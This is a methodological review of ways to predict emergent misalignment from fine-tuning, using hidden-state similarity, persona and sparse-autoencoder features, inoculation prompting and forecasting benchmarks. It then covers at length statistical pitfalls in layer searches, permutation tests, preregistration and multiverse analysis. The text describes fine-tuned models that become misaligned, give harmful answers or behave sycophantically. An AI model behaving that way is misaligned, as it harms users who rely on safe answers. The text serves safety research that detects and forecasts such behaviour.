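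Measuring a shift along a persona vector requires the fine-tuned model, so it can show which trait has changed or which of several models has become misaligned, but it can't predict either change before training. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) attempts to predict behavior before training by averaging the final-token hidden states of the training data and adding the result to the original model's hidden states as it answers. The paper compares this method with keyword matching, a language model's judgment of the data, and adding random features. The result depends on how strongly the data's features are added, and the right strength varies with the model and the task, so strength is another setting that someone could tune.

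Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for persona features using a sparse autoencoder trained on the middle layer of GPT-4o. They ranked its 2.1 million features by how much their activation rose after harmful fine-tuning, averaged over nine misaligned models and 44 prompts. They then tested the top 1,000 by adding or subtracting each one, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. One of these, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, separated misaligned from aligned models, and its activation sometimes rose before ordinary testing detected any misalignment.

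The layer was fixed, but the features were selected using misaligned models, so the separation is most convincing for models that were not used to select them. It also ranks models rather than prompts, so it addresses a different question from Li and colleagues' work.

A single direction may not suit every dataset. Li and colleagues extracted misalignment directions, which are similar to persona vectors, from versions of Olmo fine-tuned on different data. The average cosine similarity was 0.77 between the medical and financial directions, but −0.04 between the medical and insecure-code directions.

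### The transferability score

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, predicted how much fine-tuning on mathematics would change accuracy in other subjects. Their transferability score uses only the original model. They first give the model a mathematics problem with and without two solved examples in the prompt, and find the 100 autoencoder features that change most. Fifty-seven of these were also among the 100 features that fine-tuning actually changed most in Qwen2.5-7B. For another subject, such as law, the score is then

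score = average over questions x of Σⱼ [ hⱼ(examples, x) − hⱼ(x) ]²

where the sum covers those 100 features, hⱼ is the activation of feature j, and the examples are five solved questions from the new subject. A high score means that the subject depends on features that mathematics training is likely to change.

The Pearson correlation with the size of the accuracy change was 0.81 for Llama3-8B, 0.78 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.77 for Gemma2-9B. The study used one fixed layer per model, layer 25 for Llama and Qwen and layer 31 for Gemma, which is an advantage over the best-layer results above. Layers 15 and 20 also worked in Qwen.

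The choice of subjects is more of a problem. Zhang, Wang and colleagues had 14 subjects but used only those with the largest and smallest accuracy changes, apparently four of each. Leaving out the subjects in between raises the correlation. In Llama, the accuracy changes of these eight subjects have about 1.5 times the variance of all 14, which in a linear model would raise a correlation of about 0.74 to the reported 0.81.

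The small number of subjects matters even more. With eight points, a correlation of 0.81 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.25 to 0.96. The reported uncertainty of ±0.01 comes from repeating the experiment three times, so it doesn't show how much the result would change with different subjects.

They also tested the similarity between the hidden states of the training data and those of each subject, which is close to what Li and colleagues measured. This similarity had a correlation of only 0.11 with the accuracy change, compared with 0.79 for the transferability score. Losing accuracy on an exam is a different outcome from giving evil answers, so this doesn't contradict the emergent misalignment result. With eight subjects, the confidence interval around 0.11 also runs from about −0.64 to 0.76, too wide to rule out a strong relationship.

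### Predicting what brings a suppressed behavior back

Kwon and colleagues asked which system prompts revive a behavior that inoculation prompting had suppressed. They took hidden states from the fine-tuned model rather than the original, and computed cosine similarity without centering. Besides misalignment, they studied a harmless behavior, writing in capital letters. The table shows Spearman correlations between similarity and how often each prompt revived the behavior.

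| Behavior and model | Layer | Hidden-state similarity | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, 7B | 16 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, 14B | 32 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters, 7B | 27 | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters, 14B | 47 | 0.92 | −0.19 |

The negative correlations for text similarity probably arise because several of the 20 prompts in the capitalization test ask the model not to use capitals, or to write normally. These prompts are worded like the original instruction but have the opposite effect. A language model asked to judge what each prompt would do should handle them easily, so it would be a harder baseline to beat than text similarity.

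For misalignment, the prompts range from neutral or helpful instructions to open requests for bad behavior, which can also affect a model that has had no harmful training. Kwon and colleagues plot the original 7-billion-parameter model's misalignment rates for selected prompts, but they don't report how well those rates correlate with the fine-tuned model's. That correlation would show how much of the 0.89 is specific to inoculation.

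The 18 prompts in the misalignment test include the original inoculation instruction, which is very similar to the inoculated training examples and a strong trigger. If it ranks first on both measures, leaving it out lowers the Spearman correlation for hidden-state similarity from 0.89 to 0.87 in the smaller model and from 0.77 to 0.73 in the larger one. The correlation for text similarity would fall further, from 0.67 to 0.61 and from 0.51 to 0.42, so this prompt doesn't explain the advantage of hidden states.

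The layer search could explain some of the difference, because the text-embedding model had no layers to choose from. Late layers worked best for capital letters and middle layers for misalignment, which Kwon and colleagues interpret as suggesting that formatting is decided near the output and that misalignment involves something more abstract. That is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing which layers worked best, and two behaviors are too few to test it.

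The reported correlations for misalignment are averages over five fine-tuning datasets, but all five use the same 18 prompts. Adding datasets reduces the noise in each prompt's score but doesn't show whether the result holds for other prompts.

### What a fair comparison would need

| Predictor | What it ranks | Model it reads | Layer | Items compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the training data | Prompts | Original | Best correlation | About 42 bins |
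| Lasso regression | Prompts | Pretrained or original | Last | 320 or 1,414 questions |
| Toxic persona feature | Models | Original and fine-tuned | Middle, fixed | Fine-tuned models |
| Transferability score | School subjects | Original | One per model, fixed | Apparently 8 subjects |
| Similarity to inoculated examples | System prompts | Fine-tuned | Best correlation | 18 or 20 prompts |

A comparison of methods would first have to choose one outcome to predict. If that outcome is which prompts will draw harmful answers, every method should score the same prompts for the same fine-tuned models, with many answers sampled per prompt and correlations computed across individual prompts. Methods that need the fine-tuned model, or its answers to other prompts, should be compared separately from those that work before training. Each method should also have the same number of layers and settings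 to try, and the final test should use data that played no part in choosing among them. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) uses nested cross-validation, which repeats the selection inside each training portion so that the held-out outcomes can't influence it.

A study should include control models fine-tuned on the same prompts but with harmless answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) uses such controls to separate the effect of the answers from the effects of the domain and format. A predictor that gives the harmful and harmless versions of a dataset the same scores may still identify vulnerable prompts, but a developer can't use it to decide which version to avoid.

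Simple behavioral measurements are another important baseline. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, compared how often models gave unsafe answers in the training domain and in other domains. The relationship was nearly a straight line after a probit transformation, which converts a rate into the matching point on a normal curve:

Φ⁻¹(rate in the new domain) ≈ a + b · Φ⁻¹(rate in the training domain)

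They fitted a and b on four models and used them to predict the results for the fifth. The median R² was 0.67 for unsafe answers and 0.94 for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). This method requires fine-tuning the model and testing it in one domain, but it doesn't require hidden states.

Their results also show a limit of any predictor that uses only the original model and the data. When they fine-tuned only three layers on medical advice, unsafe behavior spread to do-it-yourself questions more readily if those layers were at the bottom of the model (b = 0.63) than at the top (b = 0.37). Distance in the original model is the same in both cases, so it can't predict the difference.

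*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents the closest existing benchmark, with over 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning one of 17 models on one of 32 datasets will increase a particular kind of misbehavior. An increase counts only if it is statistically significant and larger than the drift that harmless fine-tuning causes in that model. The test set contains only models and datasets that the forecasters weren't trained on.

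The best forecaster combined a language model's reading of the dataset with three simple signals, including how often each kind of misbehavior emerged in the training runs. It reached an AUROC of 0.801, while language models asked directly scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Chen and colleagues didn't test predictors based on hidden states, because many of their target models are proprietary. The benchmark measures misbehavior with multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect open-ended answers. Its forecasts are about effects on whole models rather than single prompts.

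Running the hidden-state methods on its open models would be a good start. The small number of datasets would still limit the conclusions, since a predictor that works on thousands of prompts may have been tested on only a few kinds of training data. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) addresses this by searching for new datasets that change a model in unexpected ways, which could give the competing methods many more cases to predict.

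## Testing a result after searching over layers and settings

Suppose a researcher correlates hidden-state similarity with behavior at each of a model's 32 layers and reports the highest value. Even if the two are unrelated, each layer has a 5% chance of passing a test at the 5% level. With 32 independent tests, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95³² = 0.81

The best correlation will also look large. With 20 prompts and no real effect, the largest of 32 independent correlations averages about 0.47, which is above the 0.44 needed for significance when only one layer is tested.

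| Independent tests | Chance of a false positive | Average best correlation, 20 prompts | Average best correlation, 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 81% | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| 576 | Almost 100% | 0.64 | 0.30 |

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows the problem in a BERT model with random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the model and averaged the hidden states over each sentence. They then correlated the principal components at every layer with whether the review was positive. For some combinations of layer and component, the correlation was significant at the 5% level. The title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Using standard methods of the time, they found places in its brain that seemed to respond to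 the emotions in the pictures.

### Why layers are not independent tests

Neighboring layers share most of the residual stream, so they usually rank prompts similarly and produce similar chance results. If the similarity scores at two layers correlate at 0.9 across prompts, their correlations with randomly shuffled behavior scores also correlate at 0.9 over many shuffles.

A search over 32 layers may therefore amount to only about five independent tests. The chance of a false positive is then 23%, which is well below 81% but still more than four times the nominal rate. The effective number of tests is hard to guess in advance because it depends on the model and the prompts. This number also rises when the researcher tries different pooling rules or metrics, because their results can differ more than those of neighboring layers.

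### How much a search inflates real results

Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, measured how much the best layer's score is inflated when the layer is chosen by its test score rather than on separate validation data. In these models of electrical brain activity, the inflation averaged 0.034 and reached 0.191. Selecting on test scores also changed whether the best layer beat the model's output layer in 9 of 36 comparisons.

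The inflation can be much smaller. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) tested 12 layers per model and found that choosing the best one on the test data raised the average accuracy on each task by only 0.001 to 0.019. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports no inflation, but its evidence is weaker because it compared a nested search with a setting fixed at eight dimensions. That comparison doesn't show how much a search on the test data would have added.

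How much searching inflates the best result depends mainly on how much results vary by chance. With 1,000 unrelated items, a correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.03, so the best of many layers is unlikely to be far from zero by chance alone. With the 18 instructions in Kwon and colleagues' misalignment experiment, the standard deviation is 0.24.

### Circular analysis in neuroscience

Brain researchers had this problem first, because a scan measures activity in tens of thousands of small volumes called voxels. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) calls an analysis circular if its assumptions distort its results. The usual cause is "double dipping", using the same data to decide where to look and to measure the effect there.

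In their main example, people looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers used all the data to select voxels that differed between conditions, then trained a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. It identified both the kind of object and the task with over 90% accuracy, but it did equally well on random numbers. When they selected the voxels without the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real data, it fell to chance for the task and to about 75% for the kind of object, which was still significant.

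A language model researcher would repeat this error by choosing the best layer on all the prompts and then cross-validating a predictor at that layer. The test prompts would already have influenced the choice of layer, even though the predictor was not trained on them.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues checked 134 brain-imaging papers from five leading journals and found double dipping in 42% of them. They did not conclude that all of these papers were wrong, since the distortion may be small or may not affect the main claim.

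Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, looked at correlations between brain activity and personality. In 28 of the 53 articles whose authors answered their questions, the researchers had selected voxels because they correlated with the behavior, then used the same data to report the correlation in those voxels. To illustrate the error, Vul and colleagues correlated the temperature on an Alaskan island with 3,315 stocks over ten trading days. The stocks that passed their threshold had an average correlation of −0.87 with the temperature.

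They became suspicious because many of the published correlations were higher than measurement noise should allow. The expected correlation between two measures can't exceed

√(reliability of one × reliability of the other)

where reliability is the correlation between repeated measurements. With reliabilities of 0.8 for personality and 0.7 for brain activity, the limit is about 0.75. This check also works for language models. A prompt's hidden state is essentially the same on every run, so only the behavior score is noisy. If two independent measurements of the behavior have a correlation of 0.5 across prompts, the limit is √0.5 = 0.71. A small sample can exceed the limit by chance, but a correlation of 0.9 would need an explanation.

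### Splitting the data before making any choice

One remedy is to make every choice on one part of the data and measure the result on another:

1. Divide the prompts into a development set and a test set, keeping related prompts together.
2. Use the development set to choose the layer, tokens, pooling rule, metric and any correction, and to compute the centering mean.
3. Freeze all of these and score the test set once.

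If the result is disappointing and the researcher goes back to try another layer, the test set has become part of the development data.

A correlation measured only on held-out prompts is less precise because it uses fewer prompts. If a researcher has 60 prompts and keeps 20 for testing, a test correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.77. Nested cross-validation uses the data more efficiently, because each round tests on a different part of the data and repeats the whole search over layers and settings on the rest.

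Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, predicted whether a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model would solve a programming task from its hidden state at the last prompt token, before it wrote any code. In each of 50 random splits of 444 tasks, Di Cicco chose a layer from 29 to 36 using 80% of the tasks and tested on the other 20%. The average AUROC was 0.881. The procedure chose layer 30 in 16 splits, layer 29 in 13 and layer 33 in eight. The average therefore measures the performance of the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, and doesn't show that layer 30 is better than the others.

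A held-out test keeps the search from inflating the result, but the chosen layer can still work poorly on other data. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), the standard validation procedure picked layers 4 and 5 for two of the detectors, but at those layers the detectors were weak or close to chance on most of the evaluations. For the main results, the researchers instead used later layers chosen with role-play data, and they reported the early layers as controls.

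Comparing two methods at a shared setting can put one at a disadvantage. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) tested whether a model could locate a vector added to its hidden states. At one shared setting, a probe was right 83.1% of the time and the model's own answers were right 37.7% of the time. The model's answers reached 89.6% accuracy at their best setting. For the full sweep, the researchers chose settings on two random seeds and scored them on a third. They disclose that they picked the shared setting after seeing the sweep's results.

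### Shuffling the labels and repeating the search

The other remedy uses all the data and asks how good the best result would look if similarity and behavior were unrelated:

1. Run the whole search and record the best correlation.
2. Shuffle the behavior scores among the prompts, leaving the hidden states as they are.
3. Run the same search on the shuffled data and record its best correlation.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
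5. Compute p = (1 + number of shuffled bests at least as high as the real one) / (1 + number of shuffles).

Neuroscientists have long used this maximum-statistic permutation test, which *Nonparametric permutation tests for functional neuroimaging* (2002) introduces with examples. *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* explains that the test works because a search produces at least one false positive exactly when its largest statistic passes the threshold. Each shuffle gives a prompt the same new score at every layer. This preserves the correlations between layers, so the researcher doesn't have to estimate how many independent tests the search amounts to.

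For example, a researcher might order four prompts, A to D, by how harmful the model's answers are, then search four layers for the highest Spearman correlation.

| Layer | Prompts from least to most similar to the training data | Correlation with harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | A, B, C, D | 1.0 |
| 11 | A, B, C, D | 1.0 |
| 12 | B, A, C, D | 0.8 |
| 20 | C, D, B, A | −0.8 |

Four behavior scores can be arranged in 24 ways. If the researcher had fixed layer 10 in advance, only one arrangement would give a correlation of 1, so p would be 1/24 = 0.042. But the search covers three different orders of the prompts, and an arrangement that matches any of them gives a best correlation of 1, so the correct p-value is 3/24 = 0.125. A Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the p-value by the number of tests, gives 4/24 = 0.167. This is larger than the correct value because it counts layers 10 and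 11 separately, although they rank the prompts identically.

When there are too many prompts to try every arrangement, the researcher tests a random sample of them. If 12 of 999 shuffles match or beat the real result, p is (12 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.013. Shuffling doesn't change the similarities, so the researcher only has to recalculate the correlations. A search over 576 specifications with 999 shuffles takes about 575,000 correlations, which is little computation for 20 prompts. For each shuffle, the researcher also has to repeat any step that used the behavior scores, such as dropping prompts with unusual answers.

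The statistics also need to be comparable across settings. If one metric produces a wider range of chance results than another, it will produce most of the best scores across shuffles and hide a real effect in the other. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* describes a version of the test that converts each statistic to a p-value and then uses the smallest.

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
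|---|---|---|
| A good score on held-out prompts | The frozen settings predict behavior on new prompts of the same kind | Whether other settings would do better |
| A small p-value from repeating the search | Similarity and behavior are related in at least one of the settings | How strong the relationship is, and which layer is best |

The permutation test doesn't correct the size of the best correlation. *Big Correlations in Little Studies* (Yarkoni, 2009), a reply to Vul and colleagues, argued that small samples combined with strict thresholds cause most of the exaggeration. With 20 prompts and a Bonferroni correction for 32 layers, only correlations of about 0.66 or more are significant, so every significant result will overstate a true correlation of 0.4. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) recommends reporting the uncorrected estimate and a corrected interval so readers can see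 how much the search matters.

### What to split and what to shuffle

Both remedies work only if the researcher splits or shuffles independent units. Ten items give 45 pairs, but the pairs are not independent, because one item unlike all the others lowers nine of the similarities. In a standard test that treats the pairs as independent, a correlation of 0.30 would be significant. Shuffling the items, as in RSA, gives the right threshold.

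An all-pairs design loses many pairs when the items are split into development and test sets. If seven items are for development and three are for testing, there are 21 development pairs and only three test pairs. The other 21 pairs each join a development item to a test item, so they aren't fully new and the researcher should leave them out.

Pseudoreplication means counting related observations as independent. What should count as one independent observation depends on the claim being tested. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found pseudoreplication in 12% of the papers in one issue of a leading journal and suspected it in another 36%.

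| Claim | Keep on the same side of a split | Shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| The score predicts behavior on new questions | All paraphrases of a question, and all answers to it | Scores among questions |
| It works for new kinds of training data | Everything from one dataset | Scores within each dataset, then test on a new one |
| It works for new models | Everything from one model and its close relatives | Scores within each model, then test on a new one |

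Testing a score on a hundred paraphrases of one question shows how well it works when the wording changes, but provides almost no evidence about other questions. If paraphrases of the same question are on both sides of a split, a predictor can succeed by recognizing the question. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* avoided a similar problem by keeping matched pairs of examples together when it chose the layer. *The Confidence Manifold* grouped related examples in its final test but not in its search for settings. The ungrouped search can't inflate the final score, but it may favor settings that work by recognizing a group.

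Repeating a split doesn't create new units either. Di Cicco reports an AUROC of 0.881 ± 0.008 over 50 splits, but all 50 use the same 444 tasks. A standard formula for 444 tasks, 178 of them solved, gives an uncertainty of about ±0.035. Di Cicco also tested only one model, so these data can't show whether the result holds for others.

### What a similarity score should beat

A correlation can pass both tests and still have a trivial explanation. The usual check is whether a simpler predictor performs as well.

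| Control predictor | What it would mean if it did as well |
|---|---|
| Text length | The score may only reflect the number of tokens |
| Word overlap with the reference texts | Shared vocabulary is enough |
| Similarity from a separate sentence embedder | General topic and meaning are enough |
| The same analysis in an untrained model | The words and the architecture are enough |
| The prompt's behavior before fine-tuning | The prompts were already risky |

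Hewitt and Liang (2019) applied this idea to probes in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They asked whether a probe that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on reads this information from the hidden states or learns it during its own training. Their control task gave every word a fixed random label, so a probe could succeed only by memorizing each word's label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

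On the language model ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, while a small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The network's high accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence about the hidden states. Selectivity, which is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control, also changed which layer looked best. The first layer had slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 points against 31.4).

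*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes the control task for always giving a word the same label, whereas an English word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. This makes the task unlike natural language, and the best way to solve it is pure memorization.

Cosine similarity to a fixed reference has no weights to train, so it can't memorize labels, but it can still reflect an irrelevant property of the prompts. A newer kind of control tests for this. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether inserting a hidden state from a model's reasoning would recover the correct answer. Hidden states from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. As a control, the researchers shuffled the real labels only among hidden states at the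 same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama and 0.263 in Qwen. The equivalent for a similarity score is to shuffle behavior scores only among prompts of similar length or on the same topic.

Di Cicco controlled for prompt length in two ways. A classifier given only the number of prompt tokens reached an AUROC of 0.657, and three that were more flexible did no better. Removing the linear effect of length from every coordinate of the hidden states lowered their AUROC from 0.881 to 0.842. Length therefore explains little of the result, although the difficulty or topic of the tasks could explain much more.

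An untrained model is often a strong control, because its hidden states still depend on which words are in the text. In one experiment in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat random guessing at every layer of a trained BERT, but no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 100 copies with random weights. Jeon and colleagues found that, for half of the models they tested on sleep and emotion tasks, the untrained version matched or beat the trained one.

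Similarity can also add to a control predictor without beating it by much. The partial correlation measures how closely similarity x and behavior y are related once a linear effect of the control z has been removed from both:

r(xy·z) = [ r(xy) − r(xz) r(yz) ] / √[ (1 − r(xz)²)(1 − r(yz)²) ]

If hidden-state similarity correlates with behavior at 0.6 and the sentence embedder does at 0.5, and the two predictors correlate with each other at 0.8, the partial correlation is 0.2/√0.27 = 0.38. This is the correlation between hidden-state similarity and behavior after controlling for the embedder. A noisy control removes too little of the variation it is meant to account for, so a model's behavior before fine-tuning is a weak control if the researcher sampled only one answer per prompt. If the researcher searched 32 layers for the similarity score, the permutation test should use the score's largest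 advantage over the control across those layers, rather than its highest correlation.

### E-values for many specifications

Sometimes a researcher wants to know which specifications show an effect, not only whether any do. Rognon-Vael and Rossell (2026), in *e-values for multiplicity control in multiverse analysis*, propose a method for studies that run many reasonable specifications. An e-value is a nonnegative statistic that averages at most 1 if there is no effect. By Markov's inequality, a value of 20 or more then occurs at most 5% of the time. One way to get an e-value is to convert a p-value:

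e = (1 − p + p ln p) / ( p (ln p)² )

A p-value of 0.001 converts to an e-value of about 21. To test K specifications, the researcher sorts the e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest k for which the kth e-value is at least K/(kα), and reports the first k specifications. This keeps the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false, at or below α. This holds however the tests depend on each other, so the method remains valid for layers that share most of their content.

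The cost is power. The table shows how strong a correlation has to be with 20 prompts, 32 specifications and α = 0.05.

| Method | Largest p-value that passes | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|
| One specification, fixed in advance | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| Permutation, if the 32 amount to five independent tests | 0.010 | 0.56 |
| Bonferroni | 0.0016 | 0.66 |
| E-values, if all 32 pass | 0.001 | 0.68 |
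| E-values, if only one passes | 0.00001 | 0.82 |

With this conversion, a Bonferroni correction finds everything the e-value procedure finds in any search of up to 47 specifications, and it also works under any dependence. For example, Rognon-Vael and Rossell tested 40 associations between teenagers' technology use and their well-being. Six had e-values above 20, and the e-value procedure kept four. An e-value above 20 converts to a p-value below about 0.001, which is under the Bonferroni threshold of 0.00125 for 40 tests, so the correction would have kept at least those six.

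E-values are more attractive in large searches where most specifications agree. With 576 specifications, the Bonferroni correction accepts a specification only if its p-value is below 0.00009, while the e-value procedure accepts all 576 if every p-value is below about 0.001. Researchers can also multiply e-values from independent datasets to combine the evidence.

The method needs a valid test for each specification. Rognon-Vael and Rossell's p-values rely on a regression model that is at least approximately correct and, for outcomes that aren't normally distributed, on a reasonably large sample. They describe a permutation-based alternative that is less sensitive to a wrong model, but they found nothing with it in the teenager data. The method allows any dependence between tests, but each test must still account for dependence between its own observations. If a study treats 1,800 answers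 to 18 prompts as independent, its p-values will be too small and its e-values too large.

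## Fixing choices in advance and reporting the alternatives

Researchers can correct for a search over analysis choices only if they know which options they searched. Many choices don't feel like a search, because the data seem to allow only one sensible analysis. Researchers can guard against this by fixing their choices before seeing the results and by reporting what other defensible choices would have given.

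### The garden of forking paths

Gelman and Loken argue in *The garden of forking paths* (2013) that a study can have a multiple-testing problem even if the researchers ran only one test. They write T for the test statistic, y for the data and φ for the full set of analysis choices.

| Procedure | Notation | What the researcher does |
|---|---|---|
| Preregistered test | T(y; φ) | Makes every choice before seeing the data |
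| Forking paths | T(y; φ(y)) | Runs one test, but would have run a different one on different data |
| Fishing | T(y; φ_best(y)) | Runs many tests and reports the best |

Suppose a researcher plots misalignment against similarity separately for medical and coding prompts. The trend is stronger for the medical prompts and slopes upward, so the researcher runs a single one-sided test for a positive correlation on those prompts. If there is no real relationship, choosing the test's direction to match the data gives a significant result 10% of the time at the 5% level. Also choosing the stronger of two independent groups raises this to 1 − 0.9² = 19%. This happens even if the researcher runs only one test and does not deliberately search for a significant result.

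Gelman and Loken's clearest example is a pair of psychology studies, published in the same journal and year, that compared women at peak fertility with other women. One study compared days 6–14 of the menstrual cycle with all other days, and found that women at peak fertility wore more red or pink. The other compared days 7–14 with days 17–25, and found opposite effects on the politics of single and married women. Each choice of days had precedents, but neither team had registered its choice in advance.

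Gelman and Loken argue that it is fair to criticize researchers for analyses they never ran, because a p-value already depends on data that never occurred. It is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme as the one observed, so calculating it requires assuming what the researchers would have done with other data. Gelman and Loken add that the problem is small when effects and samples are large and measurements are precise. It is likely to matter more in a study of 18 prompts than in one of 5,000 nouns.

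In a similarity analysis, the risky choices are those that depend on the behavior scores, such as dropping a prompt because its misalignment score looks odd. Centering because the raw cosines are high doesn't depend on those scores.

### Preregistering a study of public models

Preregistration means recording the analysis plan, with a date that others can check, before seeing the results. Gelman and Loken doubt that it means much for public data that researchers already know well, such as election results. It means more for language models because, even if the model and the training data are public, nobody knows how a newly fine-tuned copy will answer new prompts until someone runs it.

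| What already exists | What a plan can still fix |
|---|---|
| A public model, but no behavior scores | Every choice |
| Public scores that the researchers haven't opened | Every choice, although readers have to trust that they didn't look |
| Scores that the researchers have analyzed | The analysis of new prompts or newly fine-tuned models |

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, which used GPT-2 small, Mahale (2026) committed the plan, including the threshold for each conclusion, to a public code repository before the main run. Mahale also drafted two abstracts, one for each possible outcome, so that neither outcome could later be presented as a surprise. The commit date comes from the author's own computer, so a registry that adds its own timestamp gives stronger proof of when the plan was written.

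Plans usually change during a study. One of Mahale's seven methods crashed every time because of an error in the software library, which reduced the planned 18,480 analyses to 15,840. Mahale left the method out and reported the failure. A separate append-only file lists each deviation with its date and whether Mahale had already seen the affected result. A useful entry also gives the old rule, the new rule and the reason for the change. If the original analysis can still be run, its result belongs in the paper too.

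Results from outside the plan need their own heading, the label "exploratory" and a count of the settings tried. They can still be the most interesting part of a study, but they need a new test. Gelman and Loken describe a psychology team that found a large, significant effect and repeated the experiment with a fixed protocol before publishing. The team estimated that the second experiment had a better than 99% chance of confirming the first, but it found no significant effect (p = 0.59).

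### Running every defensible analysis

Preregistration prevents the results from influencing the choices, but the choices can still be arbitrary. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues, 2026) cites a project in which analysts independently reanalyzed each of 100 published social science findings at least five times. Only 34% of the reanalyses closely matched the original result, and 26% found no effect or the opposite effect.

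Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, therefore propose running the analysis under every reasonable combination of choices. The procedure has five steps:

1. List each choice and its defensible options.
2. Combine the options, and remove combinations that are invalid or redundant.
3. Run every remaining specification.
4. Show all the results, together with the choices behind them.
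5. Find out which choices change the result.

The second step takes the most judgment. *Multicurious*, a guide to the method (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), stresses that options defensible separately may not be defensible together. For example, an analyst who subtracts the fine-tuning centroid can't also use it as the reference. Other combinations are redundant. Once every vector has length 1, squared Euclidean distance equals 2 − 2 × cosine, so the two metrics rank prompts identically and should count as one.

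Steegen and colleagues applied the method to one of the fertility studies that Gelman and Loken had criticized. The original researchers had reported that fertility affected religiosity in opposite ways for single women and women in relationships, with a p-value of 0.012 in the first of two samples. Five choices, such as which days count as fertile, gave 120 consistent combinations for that sample, and seven of them produced a significant result. In the second sample, 88 of 210 combinations produced one.

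A grid of the p-values showed that much of the variation in the second sample came from how the analysts classified women who answered "dating or involved with only one partner". Some of these women may have considered themselves single. A clearer question would have removed the need to decide how to classify them, and cut the number of combinations to 40 in the first sample and 70 in the second. Steegen and colleagues call this deflating the multiverse, and recommend doing it through better measurement or more precise theory.

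Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, developed a closely related method. The upper part of their graph plots the estimates from lowest to highest, and marks below each one show which options produced it. They also test all the specifications jointly. Their main example is a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Of 1,728 specifications, 37 gave a significant result. They then shuffled the names among the hurricanes 500 times and reran all the specifications each time. At least 37 results were significant in 425 of the shuffled datasets, so p was 425/500 = 0.85.

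The joint test needs its own statistic, which should also be chosen in advance. When Simonsohn and colleagues tested whether a better résumé helped job applicants less if they had distinctively Black names, the joint test gave a p-value of 0.030 for the median effect but 0.162 for the number of significant results. They suggest that researchers preregister the whole set of specifications, which combines fixing choices in advance with reporting the alternatives.

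### Finding the choice that matters

A common way to find the influential choices is to fit a regression that predicts the result from the options used. This can fail when choices interact. Suppose four specifications give these correlations between similarity and misalignment:

| | Last token | Mean over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Centered | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The average is 0.40 in both rows and both columns. A regression with a separate effect for each choice would therefore estimate both effects as zero, although changing either choice alone moves every result by 0.40.

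Rewolinski and colleagues instead compare specifications that differ in only one choice:

importance of a choice = the average, over all settings of the other choices, of the spread in results across its options

Measuring spread by the range gives both choices in the example an importance of 0.40. An analyst can also replace the average with the maximum to find a choice that usually has little effect but occasionally changes the result completely.

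### A multiverse of circuits

Mahale's study is a multiverse analysis of circuit discovery, the search for the part of a model's network that produces a particular behavior. It shows how much defensible settings can change a claim about a language model's internals, though it doesn't involve hidden-state similarity. The model's task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name.

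The specifications combined seven choices, including the search method, how to disable the rest of the network and how to score a circuit. Of the 15,840 that ran, 8,279 yielded no circuit that met the threshold. For the other 7,561, a fixed program turned each circuit into a claim about where in the model it mainly lies and how many components it involves. If n_c specifications led to claim c and N is the total, the share of pairs that disagree is

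1 − Σ_c n_c(n_c − 1) / [ N(N − 1) ]

This came to 73.2%. The most common claim, at 41.1%, was a circuit with many components mainly in early layers. The second most common, at 28.5%, was a circuit with few components mainly in late layers.

Circuit size accounts for much of this conflict. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections led to the same claim. Judging by the published counts, it was the early-layer claim, and these circuits make up about 87% of those that led to it. A circuit with 10,000 of the model's 32,491 connections explains little, and random circuits of that size also all lead to a single claim.

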